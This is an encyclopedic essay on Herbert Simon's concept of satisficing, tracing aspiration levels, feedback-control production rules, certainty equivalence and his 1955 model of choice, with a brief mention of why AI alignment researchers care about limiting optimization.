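# Satisficing and aspiration levels: Herbert Simon's alternative to maximizing, from 1950s economics to AI alignment

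## Economic man, feedback and aspiration levels around 1950

Satisficing means searching until an option is good enough by a stated standard, then taking it. The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) proposed it in the mid-1950s as an account of how people and organizations decide. Economic theory assumed that they choose the best available option, which Simon thought no real person could do.

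Someone who needs a pair of jeans and has eight shops within reach could try on every pair, score each for fit, wear and price, and go back for the one with the highest score. Or they could decide beforehand what will do, say a pair that fits and costs no more than $60, and buy the first such pair they find, perhaps in the second shop. World Wide Words, a website on the English language, also uses jeans as its example: a better pair may exist, but hardly one so much better that it justifies testing them all. An aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* describes a consumer who sets an aspiration level, examines possible purchases and stops when one of them reaches it. Both methods may end with the same jeans, but they differ in when the search stops and how much the shopper has to know.

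### What a maximizer must know

The shopper who tries everything is a maximizer, an agent that searches for and takes the option with the highest value, or highest expected value, of some function. In economics this is usually a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The numbers need not measure pleasure or any other mental state. Economists start from preferences, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) names the two properties that preferences must have to count as fully rational. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitivity means, for example, that someone who prefers blue jeans to black and black to grey also prefers blue to grey. Under some further technical conditions, a utility function can represent these preferences, and choosing what one likes best is then the same as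 choosing the highest number.

An order of preference is no longer enough once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the shopper can buy a decent pair on the spot, with a utility of 6, or order a finer pair from a catalogue that takes no returns. The catalogue pair has a 70 per cent chance of fitting, which would be worth 9, and a 30 per cent chance of not fitting, which would be worth 1. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, here 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. That is more than 6, so the maximizer orders from the catalogue. In general, if Pₐ(s) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and V(s) is the utility of that outcome, the maximizer takes the action for which

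EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) × V(s)

is largest, where the sum runs over all the outcomes the action may have. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers now matter. Lower the 9 to a 7 and the three outcomes keep their order, but the expected utility of the catalogue pair falls to 5.2 and the maximizer buys in the shop.

When the probabilities are unknown, game theory offers the max-min rule, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. A shopper who follows it compares worst outcomes of 6 and 1 and doesn't use the catalogue. Expected utility and max-min lead to different choices about the jeans, but both require the shopper to consider every action and all its possible outcomes before choosing.

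A maximizer of expected utility therefore needs to know all the options, the outcomes of each, the probabilities of those outcomes and a complete ranking of them. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, gives a similar list and adds Simon's later comment that such a chooser sees the whole future in a single view. The list is so long because each choice affects later ones. Ten purchases in a row with ten options at each make ten billion possible sequences, and the maximizer must also know the probabilities of their outcomes.

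Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described the traditional "economic man" as having clear and voluminous knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and the skill to compute which action ranks highest. Simon pointed out that economic man must also specify the exact nature of every outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. He claimed there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations, or could, in choices of any complexity. But he granted that he could not rule out an unconscious mind that calculates better than the conscious one, and he called the basis of his own alternative "casual empiricism".

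Others had objected to economic man before Simon. Giarlotta and Petralia point to the Historical School in Germany and Britain and to American institutionalists such as Thorstein Veblen, who had attacked the psychology of economic man around the turn of the century. They also point to George Katona, who in 1951 examined investment, consumption and saving from a psychologist's standpoint. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, economic theorists were arguing over whether people maximize expected utility under risk, and whether they should. Giarlotta and Petralia credit Simon with the first formal statement of how an agent with limited powers might choose instead. He could draw on engineering and psychology, which both already worked with targets.

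### Negative feedback and the setpoint

A thermostat is the usual example from engineering. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 degrees. This is the setpoint, the value at which a regulator is meant to hold a variable. If the thermometer inside reads 17, the 3-degree gap switches the heating on, and when the room reaches 20 degrees the heating goes off. If someone then opens a window, the temperature falls and the heating starts again.

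Engineers call this feedback because the result of the action, the temperature of the room, comes back as the input to the next action. They call it negative because the action reduces the gap. In positive feedback the action widens the gap, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. More sophisticated regulators than the household thermostat also vary their output with the size of the gap. With a target of 20 degrees, one that halves the remaining gap every ten minutes takes the room from 17 degrees to 18.5, then 19.25, then about 19.6.

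The thermostat needs only a reading, a setpoint and a connection that acts in the right direction. It doesn't need a weather forecast, figures on the insulation of the walls or a list of heating plans to rank. It also doesn't heat the room as much as the boiler allows, since with a setpoint of 20 degrees, 25 is as much an error as 15. A setpoint can be missed in either direction, unlike the aspiration level of the shopper who would pay up to $60 for jeans and has no objection to paying $40.

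Simon knew this theory well. The annotated bibliography *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* lists a 1952 paper in which he applied it to controlling factory production. It also lists W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer in the study of self-regulating systems, among Simon's influences.

### The aspiration level in psychology

The term "aspiration level" comes from the psychologists around Kurt Lewin, a member of the Gestalt school, which studied perception and behaviour as organized wholes. Callebaut traces the roots of satisficing to their work. They used the term for the score a person sets as a goal for the next trial of a task. If a player lands five of ten rings on a peg and says she will try for seven in the next round, her aspiration level is seven. If she then lands six, she has improved but still failed by her own standard, whereas a player who had aimed for four would count six as a success.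 Each player can then set a new goal based on the result, so the standard changes with experience.

Simon adopted the term "aspiration level" and credited it to psychology. Simon (1953), *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, an early draft of the paper later printed under the same title, imagined a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon wrote that psychological theory would set the line between acceptable and unacceptable prices at the man's aspiration level, while economic theory would set it at the price where he is indifferent between selling and keeping the house. These prices can be very different, because the price of indifference depends on what the house is worth to him if he keeps it, while his aspiration level can rise after a few good offers and fall after a run of bad ones, even if the house and its uses stay the same.

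The borrowing also changed how the term was used. The ring-thrower sets a goal for her own performance, and she will throw all ten rings whatever goal she has stated. The seller uses his goal to judge other people's offers and decide when to stop looking.

### Simon up to 1952

Simon came to economics from the study of public administration. In *Herbert Simon*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he recalled directing a research group at Berkeley from 1939 to 1942 while writing a dissertation on administrative decision-making for the University of Chicago in his spare time. The dissertation became his first major book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947). In 1942 he took a post in political science at the Illinois Institute of Technology, which brought him back to Chicago and into the circle of the Cowles Commission, a research body that joined economic theory to mathematics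 and statistics. In 1949, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he moved to the Graduate School of Industrial Administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, later Carnegie Mellon University. Although he criticized maximizing, he also used it there, working out optimal rules for industrial decisions with colleagues including Franco Modigliani and John Muth. He developed the ideas of the 1955 paper in discussions with four collaborators in the summer of 1952. He wrote the first draft as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and developed it further with the Cowles Commission under a contract with the Office of Naval Research.

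### The word "satisfice"

Garg (2018), in *satisfice*, dates the earliest known use of the verb "satisfice" to 1561, as a synonym of "satisfy", and explains Simon's version as apparently a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Accounts of when Simon introduced satisficing differ by almost a decade, largely because some date the idea and others the word.

Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933-1947)*, traces the theory to *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Much in the book supports this. Simon listed three ways actual behaviour falls short of objective rationality: people know only some of the consequences of their choices, they cannot fully anticipate how much they will value those consequences, and they think of only a few of the possible alternatives. But the word "satisfice" does not occur in the first edition. The book also contains a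 criterion of efficiency, by which an administrator picks the alternative that yields the largest result for the resources used. Some later readers have concluded that the book describes a maximizer, although Simon, looking back, thought it described a satisficer.

In 1955 Simon cited the book for a related argument, that the problems of a firm's internal structure would largely disappear if its members had the rationality of economic man. So 1947 is a fair date for the diagnosis. The rule that a chooser takes the first satisfactory alternative he finds appears in the 1953 draft and again in the 1955 paper. Callebaut, who places the beginnings of the concept in the 1940s, also credits the 1955 paper with this stop rule.

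Simon still did not use the verb "satisfice" in 1955. He wrote of "satisfactory" pay-offs, and in the last sentence of that year's paper he called the house seller's rough adjustments "good enough". He introduced the word in 1956 in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, an article for psychologists, writing that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". World Wide Words gives the same year, and adds that Simon extended his ideas in two books of 1957, *Models of Man* and *Administrative Behavior*. The latter was a second edition of a 1947 book, and readers can easily misdate the word to 1947 because it appears in the new introduction, where people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize".

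The term "bounded rationality" also dates from 1957, according to Giarlotta and Petralia. It means reasonable choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. Satisficing is only one way such an agent might choose. Callebaut complains that defenders of optimization often conflate the two and then dismiss both as a small amendment to the theory of optimal search.

Simon held that real decision-makers stop at an option that meets their aspiration level, and that a theory of choice should describe how they get there. Most economists continued to model people as maximizers. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon named Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman among those who had placed the descriptive study of decisions outside economics, and who would grant it full autonomy as long as it didn't claim to be closely related to genuine economic inquiry. The best-known argument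 on their side is that a theory may treat agents as maximizers if their behaviour fits, whatever goes on in their heads. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, take a third position. They want to limit optimization because they worry that a machine, unlike the minds Simon started from, may be quite capable of maximizing but have an objective that its designers got wrong.

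## Servomechanisms in production planning: the route through control theory

A servomechanism is a device that corrects its errors by negative feedback, as a thermostat does. Around 1950, in work funded by the US Air Force, Simon examined whether a factory could set its production rate the same way.

The Air Force wanted to know how American industry would cope with a sudden mobilization. According to Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, it set up Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in 1947 to speed up its planning. George Dantzig, the project's chief mathematician, worked out linear programming, which finds the cheapest mix of activities within given limits when costs and resource needs rise in proportion to each activity's level. Computers of the time could not handle the full problem, so the planners broke it into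 simpler pieces and accepted plans that fell short of the optimum. In 1949 SCOOP and the Bureau of the Budget gave Carnegie's new business school a three-year grant to study planning inside individual firms, especially how they adjust production when outside demand changes.

The economist William Cooper directed the project. He and the mathematician Abraham Charnes applied linear programming to the blending of aviation gasoline. Simon and Charles Holt, an engineer turned economist, used servomechanisms to derive rules for scheduling production at the White Motor Company's truck assembly plant. Klein reports that Holt and Simon saw their approach as the polar opposite of linear programming. A linear program needs a full description of the problem and yields the best plan before anyone acts, whereas a servomechanism needs only a rule for reacting to errors as they appear. In both cases, the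 Air Force insisted on methods that people without mathematical training could use.

### The factory as a feedback loop

*On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (Simon, 1952) treats the simplest case, a factory that makes a single product. *Application of Feed Back Control Theory in Production and Inventory Control* (Raju, 1965), a master's report that draws on Simon's paper, goes through a model of this kind step by step. Customers' orders reduce the stock of goods. The manager compares the stock with a target and sets production according to the difference. Production adds to the stock, and the manager compares it with the target again. Orders affect this loop from outside, as the weather affects a heated room, but nothing in the loop affects them.

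Suppose a works sells 20 tonnes of cement a week and aims to keep 100 tonnes in stock. At the start of each week the manager applies the rule

production = 20 + k × (100 − stock)

where k sets the strength of the correction. With k at 0.5, he makes the usual 20 tonnes plus half of any shortfall. Now demand rises to 25 tonnes and stays there. In the first week the stock is still on target, so he makes 20, sells 25 and ends with 95. In the second week he makes 22.5 and ends with 92.5, and in the third he makes 23.75 and ends with 91.25.

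The stock stops changing when production equals sales. The correction must then supply the extra 5 tonnes a week, which at k = 0.5 requires a shortfall of 10 tonnes, so the stock settles at 90. Engineers call this lasting shortfall the steady-state error. It equals 5/k, so a stronger correction leaves a smaller error.

A correction can also be too strong. Each week the distance between the stock and its resting level is multiplied by 1 − k. At k = 0.5 the distance halves. When k is between 1 and 2, the stock jumps from one side of the resting level to the other, but the jumps shrink. At k = 2 they stay the same size, and above 2 they grow. The rule is therefore stable (the effect of a disturbance fades) only when k is between 0 and 2.

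If production responds a week late, for example because materials have to be ordered, the manager is correcting last week's shortfall. If x is the stock's distance from its resting level, next week's x is this week's x minus k times last week's. Assuming that x is multiplied by a fixed number z each week gives z² − z + k = 0. For k above 0.25 the solutions are complex numbers, so the stock moves in waves whose height changes by a factor of √k a week. The waves die out only if k is below 1. The table shows the stock at the end of each week after the rise in demand.

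| Week | k = 0.5, no delay | k = 2, no delay | k = 0.5, one week late | k = 1, one week late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 91.25 | 95 | 87.5 | 90 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 95 |
| 5 | 90.3 | 95 | 88.75 | 100 |
| 6 | 90.2 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Raju found that a common stock-control system, in which the manager reviews the stock at fixed intervals and orders whatever is missing, produces the endless six-period wave shown in the last column. The delay also limits this rule's accuracy. Without the delay, the manager can reduce the steady-state error to just over 2.5 tonnes before the system becomes unstable, but with it only to just over 5 tonnes.

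### The Laplace transform

In a factory that adjusts its output continuously, stock and production obey differential equations, which relate quantities to their rates of change. Simon introduced economists to the engineers' tool for such equations, the Laplace transform. It turns a function of time f(t) into a function of a new variable s,

F(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) e^(−st) dt

and its use is that taking a rate of change becomes multiplying by s. A differential equation thus becomes ordinary algebra.

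Let I, P and L stand for the transforms of stock, production and orders, each measured from its level before the change in demand. Stock changes at the rate of production minus orders, so sI = P − L. The manager's rule is P = −kI. Putting the two together gives

I = −L / (s + k)

and both properties of the system can be read off this expression. For stability, one looks for the values of s that make the denominator zero. Here the only one is −k, which means that a disturbance fades as e^(−kt), so any positive k will do. (The upper limit of 2 in the weekly version comes from looking at the stock only once a week, which allows the manager to overcorrect before he sees the result.) For the steady state, one multiplies the expression by s and lets s go to zero. A lasting rise of 5 in orders has the transform 5/s, which leaves the stock at −5/k, or 10 tonnes short when k is 0.5, as before.

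The method also helps in finding better rules. Suppose the manager starts from last week's production instead of a fixed 20 tonnes, and adds one multiple of the shortfall and another multiple of the amount by which the shortfall has grown. Production now stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, so the steady-state error disappears. Without the second term, production and stock would keep rising and falling indefinitely. Raju simulated an equivalent rule on an IBM computer and got the best results with both multipliers at 1. With those values, the manager of the cement works would make 20 tonnes in the first week, 30 in the second and 25 from then on, and the stock would be back at 100 by the end of the second week. He needs no forecast, because the rule amounts to making twice last week's sales minus those of the week before.

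But if demand rises to 25 tonnes for one week only, the same manager makes 30 tonnes the next week, then 15, then 20. His stock is soon right again, but production swings, with overtime one week and idle workers the next. To choose between rules, he has to say how much he minds fluctuations in stock and in production.

Simon therefore added a cost criterion. In Raju's version, orders rise and fall in a regular wave of height a and frequency w. The cost is C₁ times the square of the height of the production wave, plus C₂ times the square of the height of the stock wave. The cheapest height for the production wave is then

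b = aC₂ / (C₁w² + C₂)

For slow waves, w is small and b is close to a, so production should follow orders. For fast waves, b is close to zero, so the factory should produce steadily and let the stock rise and fall instead. If the two costs imply that production should follow half of a ten-week wave, it should follow 96 per cent of a fifty-week wave and 20 per cent of a five-week one. This is an optimum, and Simon wrote in the abstract that the criterion could serve for comparing rules "or constructing an optimal rule". Optimization was therefore part of the servomechanism work as early as 1952.

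### "Rational" and "adaptive" behaviour

Simon nevertheless saw the servomechanism as an alternative to economic man. He and Cooper explained this in a 1955 comment, quoted by Klein, on a study of business forecasts by Franco Modigliani and a co-author. They wrote that economic man "continually strives to attain optimal positions", which they called "rational" behaviour. They described an "adaptive" system as one that adjusts to changes quickly and successfully enough to stay out of trouble, and gets along "well enough" without maximizing anything in a precise sense.

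Cooper and Simon's examples explain why a decision-maker might do without good forecasts. A farmer who can turn his orchard heaters up or down during a frosty night can live with a much rougher forecast than a meteorologist would accept. A radio engineer does not know when static will occur or what form it will take, but he knows its likely limits and can add a circuit to suppress it. Cooper and Simon also objected that the study they were discussing had no place for plain mistakes, which have nothing to do with uncertainty. They preferred models in which people repeatedly make mistakes and correct them.

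"Well enough" is very close to the "good enough" of Simon's other 1955 paper. But Cooper and Simon thought that people's behaviour is partly rational and partly adaptive. They also thought that a control system can include predictions, although these easily cause growing oscillations unless the system responds to them cautiously. They then proposed asking which combination of rational and adaptive rules would be optimal, given the cost of information. Someone who designs an adaptive system this way is still optimizing, because they are looking for the best set of rules.

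There was little evidence at the time on how well either approach worked in practice. Simon and Holt (1954), in *The Control of Inventories and Production Rates*, surveyed the field and found that industry had hardly begun to use rules that respond to changing conditions. They expected practical rules to come from a combination of feedback theory, forecasting and the calculus of variations, a mathematical method for finding optimal paths. *Control as an Organizational Process*, a later study of safety at one industrial plant, gives the adaptive view some support. Managers could not forecast the results of their safety decisions with any accuracy, but a set of separate feedback loops worked adequately. The study covered only that plant, and its finding leaves open whether some other arrangement would have done better.

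### How the feedback rules became optimal rules

In a 1952 memorandum, Simon asked under what conditions the best path for production would obey equations simple enough for the Laplace transform. According to Klein, he answered that the cost to be minimized must be quadratic, that is, depend on the squares of the quantities involved. The slope of a quadratic curve changes at a constant rate, so the condition for its lowest point is a linear equation, which the transform requires. Most other cost curves give nonlinear equations, so the method does not work for them.

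At the cement works, the two approaches can lead to the same output. Suppose the manager expects to sell 20 tonnes next week. He equally dislikes departing from his usual output and ending the week with a stock other than 100 tonnes, and he measures each by the square of the difference in tonnes. If the stock is E tonnes short and he makes x tonnes extra, his cost is x² + (E − x)², which is lowest when x is half of E. This is the feedback rule with k = 0.5. An observer who saw only his output could not tell whether he corrects errors by habit or minimizes a quadratic cost one week at a time. As an optimizer, he would be solving the wrong problem here, because he still forecasts sales of 20 tonnes when they have risen to 25.

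Project SCOOP ended in 1953, when the Eisenhower administration cut the defence budget and dropped programmes that looked like economic planning. Holt and Simon continued with funding from the Office of Naval Research, in a project that Holt had led since 1952. Modigliani and later John Muth also worked on it. The group interviewed managers at 15 companies and chose a paint factory near Pittsburgh, which regularly made and stocked about 1,500 items and supplied 27 district warehouses and stores. Its managers had to decide every month how much to produce and how many people to employ, while demand varied with the seasons and was hard to predict.

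The team approximated the factory's costs by quadratic curves. Too much stock costs money to store and too little leads to delayed orders and extra machine set-ups, so a U-shaped curve was a reasonable fit. They derived linear rules for production and the size of the workforce from these curves. Someone with a desk calculator could work out the constants in three hours, and after that each month's decision took five minutes. The team then compared six years of the factory's actual performance with what the rules would have achieved, and estimated that the rules would have saved 8.5 per cent of costs a year. Because the rules' designers made this estimate from past data, it is weaker evidence than a trial. Even if the team had estimated the costs at double or half their true value, following the resulting rules would have cost only 11 per cent more than following the correct ones.

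Uncertain demand was the main obstacle. A maximizer of expected utility needs the probability of every possible level of sales, and no paint factory has such figures for hundreds of products. Simon proved that when costs are quadratic, the manager can plan as if the average expected sales were certain, and his first decision will still be the best one. Simon called this result certainty equivalence.

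A single week at the cement works shows why it holds. Let sales next week be either 20 or 30 tonnes, with equal chances, and let the cost be the square of the difference between production and sales. If the manager makes 25, the cost is 25 in both cases. If he makes 26, it is 36 or 16, which averages 26. In general

expected cost = (production − average sales)² + variance of sales

where the variance measures how widely sales are spread around their average. The manager's decision has no effect on the variance, so he can ignore it.

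The result depends on the cost curve being quadratic. If a lost sale costs 4 a tonne and a surplus costs 1 a tonne, making 25 now costs 12.5 on average and making 30 costs only 5, so a manager who plans for average sales will choose badly. Simon, Holt and Modigliani knew that the quadratic form was a simplification, and defended it because it made calculation much easier with little loss of accuracy. They simplified the problem so that a maximizer had less to know and compute, then solved the simplified version exactly.

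Forecasting at Carnegie developed in the same way. To estimate average sales, the team used a method that Holt had learned from the consultant Robert Brown and extended to trends and seasons. It corrects the last forecast by a fraction of its error. If the forecast was 20, sales were 25 and the fraction is 0.2, the next forecast is 21. This too is a feedback rule, and people adopted it because it was easy to calculate and worked fairly well. Muth then worked backwards from the method to a pattern of sales for which it gives the best possible forecast, in which some changes in sales are permanent and others last only one period.

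Other researchers also used feedback theory to optimize. *Application of Discrete Variable Servo Theory to Inventory Control* (1955) derives the reorder rule that minimizes the variance of the stock. *An Approach to Linear Inventory-Production Rules* (1958) gives a method for choosing the constants of a linear rule that best balance fluctuations in stock against fluctuations in production. Holt, Modigliani and Muth (1956) expected their quadratic costs to suit many other firms. QuantEcon, a set of online lectures in economics, still teaches the paint-factory model as an exercise in dynamic optimization.

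### What Simon took from control theory

Klein argues that bounded rationality grew out of these projects. Simon had to approximate because his clients had little data and little computing power, and he concluded that economists should model consumers and entrepreneurs as people who approximate too. The documents she quotes partly support her. In a 1954 memorandum for the Navy, Simon and Holt wrote that a theory of rational decisions must be a theory of how to decide "given certain kinds of information and certain computing capacities". But Simon had already described the limits of administrators' knowledge and foresight in 1947, before the Air Force grant. The factory work therefore can't have given him that diagnosis, though it did give him practical experience of those limits and a mathematical model of behaviour that copes with change without foreseeing it.

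Satisficing also requires a rule for when to stop searching and an aspiration level that changes with experience. The servomechanism has neither, so Simon needed to draw on psychology for them. The cement manager adjusts a single quantity toward a fixed target and never looks for alternatives, so he doesn't need a stopping rule.

The mathematics of control theory took the Carnegie group most of the way back to optimization. Muth went on to develop rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's forecasts agree on average with the predictions of the correct economic model. This assumes far more ability than Simon thought economic agents had. The same issue strained Simon's relations with mathematical economists. Assous, Brette and colleagues (2022), in *Herbert Simon's Experience at the Cowles Commission (1947-1954)*, find that he and the Commission had irreconcilable conceptions of optimality,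 which threatened their shared interest in operational research.

Researchers elsewhere took up the adaptive side of the work. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, argued that researchers who simulate organizations as networks of feedback loops assume bounded rationality, usually without saying so. In Hungary, Kornai and Martos (1973), in *Autonomous Control of the Economic System*, applied the idea to a whole economy. They compared its routine functions to breathing and digestion, which the body regulates without conscious thought, and to the simple servomechanisms aboard a spaceship. In their model, producers and consumers make routine adjustments by responding to the level of stocks, without needing prices or a planner's orders. Kornai and Martos worked out the conditions under which such an economy survives and remains stable, which is a much weaker requirement than making the best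 possible use of its resources.

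## Simon's 1955 model: search until an option is satisfactory

Most choices, unlike the cement manager's, are between separate options, such as jobs, chess moves or offers for a house, and the decision-maker may have to find the options first. Simon took up choices of this kind in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he looked for a definition of rational choice that fits the information and computing power people actually have. He thought a theory of choice should take the limits of the mind as given, just as it would take an animal's top speed as given, even though both limits lie within the chooser. McSweeney notes in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that Simon called choice within these limits "approximate" rationality.

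### The parts of the model

Take a traveller with a plane to catch, whose employer will pay for any way of getting to the airport. Simon's model has six elements, and her choice might fill them in like this:

| Element | Meaning | The traveller |
|---|---|---|
| A | all the alternatives | train, taxi, bus, a lift from a neighbour |
| Å | the alternatives she considers | train, taxi |
| S | the possible outcomes | an hour early, ten minutes early, missed flight |
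| V(s) | the pay-off of each outcome | 10, 8 and 0 |
| Sₐ | the outcomes that alternative a may lead to | train: an hour early or missed flight; taxi: an hour early or ten minutes early |
| Pₐ(s) | their probabilities | train: 0.95 and 0.05; taxi: 0.2 and 0.8 |

Simon set out three "classical" rules for choosing. The traveller takes the train under the expected utility rule (9.5 against 8.4 for the taxi) and the taxi under the max-min rule. The third is the certainty rule, under which someone who knows exactly what each alternative will lead to takes the one with the highest pay-off. If the traveller trusts the timetable completely and is sure the taxi will hit traffic, she takes the train.

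She can apply any of these rules to the train and the taxi alone, without considering the bus or the neighbour. So she can overlook some options and still maximize over the rest. Giarlotta and Petralia trace a line of economic research on "limited consideration" to this part of the model. In one such theory, firms use marketing to get their products into the set that buyers consider. Simon broke with maximizing in his next step, when he simplified the pay-offs.

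### Satisfactory or unsatisfactory

Simon let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. For games he allowed three values, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With two values, the aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes, such as the $15,000 that the house seller regards as acceptable.

The chooser now decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks among the alternatives she considers for one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If the traveller only wants to catch her plane, she can take the taxi, since both its outcomes get her there in time, but not the train, which the railway may cancel. She can choose without knowing any probabilities or deciding how much better it is to arrive an hour early than ten minutes early.

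The word "all" makes the rule strict. Even a one-in-a-million chance of cancellation would rule out the train, just as a 5 per cent chance does, and the taxi passes only because the example leaves out breakdowns. Simon's 1953 draft included two milder rules. One allows the chooser to accept an alternative if its expected pay-off is at least some amount k, and the other if the probability of getting less than k is small enough. With k at 8, the train passes the first rule because its expected pay-off is 9.5, and it passes the second if the traveller will accept a 5 per cent chance of missing her flight. Both rules require probabilities, and Simon left both rules out of the published paper.

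An obvious objection to two-valued pay-offs is that any sensible seller would rather get $25,000 for the house than $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon replied that the simplification suits situations where offers arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. It also suits a seller to whom extra money above a certain price matters so little that he loses almost nothing by treating all higher prices as equal. Neither case covers a seller who has both offers in front of him and could use the other $9,000. In the paper's appendix, a seller who gets several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest, so even Simon's satisficer maximizes when the comparison is easy. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, go further and treat the aspiration level as the step in a utility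 function.

### Finding out only what matters

A chooser may at first have little idea what her alternatives lead to. A maximizer has to find out about all of them, but a satisficer can start from the outcomes she wants and investigate only the alternatives that might lead there. Once she finds one that is sure to be satisfactory, more information cannot improve her choice, since no pay-off is higher than 1. Simon pointed out that she therefore doesn't have to estimate what further information would cost.

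Simon thought chess players choose many of their moves this way in the middle and end of a game. At move 20, for example, White has in mind some clearly won positions he might reach by move 30. He picks a move that might lead to one of them and works through Black's possible replies. If Black has a reply that avoids them all, White drops the move and tries another. If he comes across other winning positions along the way, he can add them to his targets. He has to recognize a won position, but he doesn't have to grade every position on a fine scale.

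Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions and had to examine fewer than 100 move sequences in each. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, or roughly 32 choices for each move. Checking them all at a million a second would take about 30 billion years.

This was a rough estimate, and the positions suited the method. In the draft, Simon called them "combinations", the chess term for a series of forcing moves, which leave the opponent few replies to check. In the paper, he said the method would reduce the search only if players could recognize a good share of the won positions as won. In a quiet position with no clear win in sight, White would have no target to work back from. Much of the reduction also comes from White's sense of which moves are worth trying. A player without that sense could use the same standard for stopping and still examine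 far more lines first.

A player can also be wrong about which positions are satisfactory. In the draft, Simon defined a plan of attack as a move that leads to a set of positions the player regards as satisfactory. Because the attacker's calculations are incomplete, the defender looks for a line the attacker has misjudged. He may also counter-attack on a part of the board the attacker has ignored.

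Simon drew a second comparison, with linear programming, the planning method that came out of Project SCOOP. A plan is feasible if it stays within given limits, for example on labour and steel. A feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan has a higher pay-off. A planner who only wants a pay-off of at least a certain amount can treat that minimum as another limit and accept any plan that stays within all the limits.

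Suppose the planner has 1,000 tonnes of steel and 600 workers to divide between tanks and trucks. A tank takes 20 tonnes and 10 workers and is worth 3 points, while a truck takes 5 tonnes and 5 workers and is worth 1. Her required pay-off is 130 points. A plan for 30 tanks and 40 trucks takes 800 tonnes and 500 workers and is worth 130, so she can stop searching. The optimal plan, 40 of each, is worth 160, so no plan would satisfy her if she required 170. If she keeps raising the required pay-off until no plan meets it, she will have found the optimum. Simon considered the feasibility test good enough for practical purposes as long as the planner can set the required pay-off "reasonably".

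In his Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can find the best solution to a simplified problem, as Simon's team did for the paint factory, or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. He thought neither was better in general.

### Pay-offs without a common scale

A maximizer must be able to rank any two outcomes, which is hard when they differ in several respects. Simon saw this difficulty in 1934–35, when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly and kept disagreeing about how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervisors. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did as much good in one use as in the other, but nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green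 space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

The 1955 model allows for such cases by making the pay-off a list of numbers, V₁, V₂ and so on, each with an aspiration level of its own, k₁, k₂ and so on. An outcome is satisfactory if

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

and the numbers need no common scale. Simon gave the example of someone who compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. Suppose she cares only about pay and travel, and wants at least $60,000 a year and a journey to work of at most 40 minutes. Three employers are looking for someone like her:

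| Job | Salary | Journey | Satisfactory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $90,000 | 70 minutes | no |
| School | $62,000 | 35 minutes | yes |
| Hospital | $70,000 | 25 minutes | yes |

She can turn down the bank without working out how many dollars an hour of travel is worth to her. Economists usually assume that she has such a rate of exchange, and represent it with indifference curves, which join combinations of pay and travel that she likes equally. But if she hears of the school first, she will take that job, even though the hospital pays more and is closer. A maximizer who knew of both jobs would never choose the school, whatever her rate of exchange.

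Simon used the same method for group decisions. Here the numbers are the pay-offs of different people, and an outcome is satisfactory if it gives each of them enough. Simon already saw organizations this way. Following the business executive Chester Barnard, he held that a firm survives as long as its employees, investors, customers and suppliers all have enough reason to stay. He noted in his Nobel lecture that survival requires a positive profit, but not the largest possible one.

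Uncertainty fits the same pattern if the numbers are the possible pay-offs of one alternative. If the aspiration level is the same for all of them, it becomes a guaranteed minimum. A traveller who insists on a pay-off of at least 5 whatever happens will take the taxi. She would also take it under the max-min rule, but she would have to compare the worst pay-offs of all the alternatives. With an aspiration level, she can stop at the first alternative whose worst pay-off is at least 5.

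The more levels there are, the fewer options reach them all. If each requirement rules out half of all jobs, independently of the others, one job in sixteen meets four requirements and about one in a thousand meets ten.

### How aspirations rise and fall

So far, the chooser may find no satisfactory option or several. Simon dealt with this by assuming that people examine alternatives one after another and adjust when they fail. The whole procedure then has five steps:

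1. Decide which outcomes are satisfactory.
2. Take one of the alternatives under consideration and find out enough to tell whether all its possible outcomes are satisfactory.
3. If they are, choose it and stop.
4. If they are not, go on to the next alternative.
5. If none of them will do, lower the aspiration level, look for further alternatives, or do both, and try again.

When several options are satisfactory, the searcher chooses the first one found. A chess player who has found a forced mate plays it without checking whether there is another. Simon admitted that nobody could predict which mate the player would choose, because there was no theory of the order in which players discover moves. The house sale is easier to predict because the seller receives offers in a definite order.

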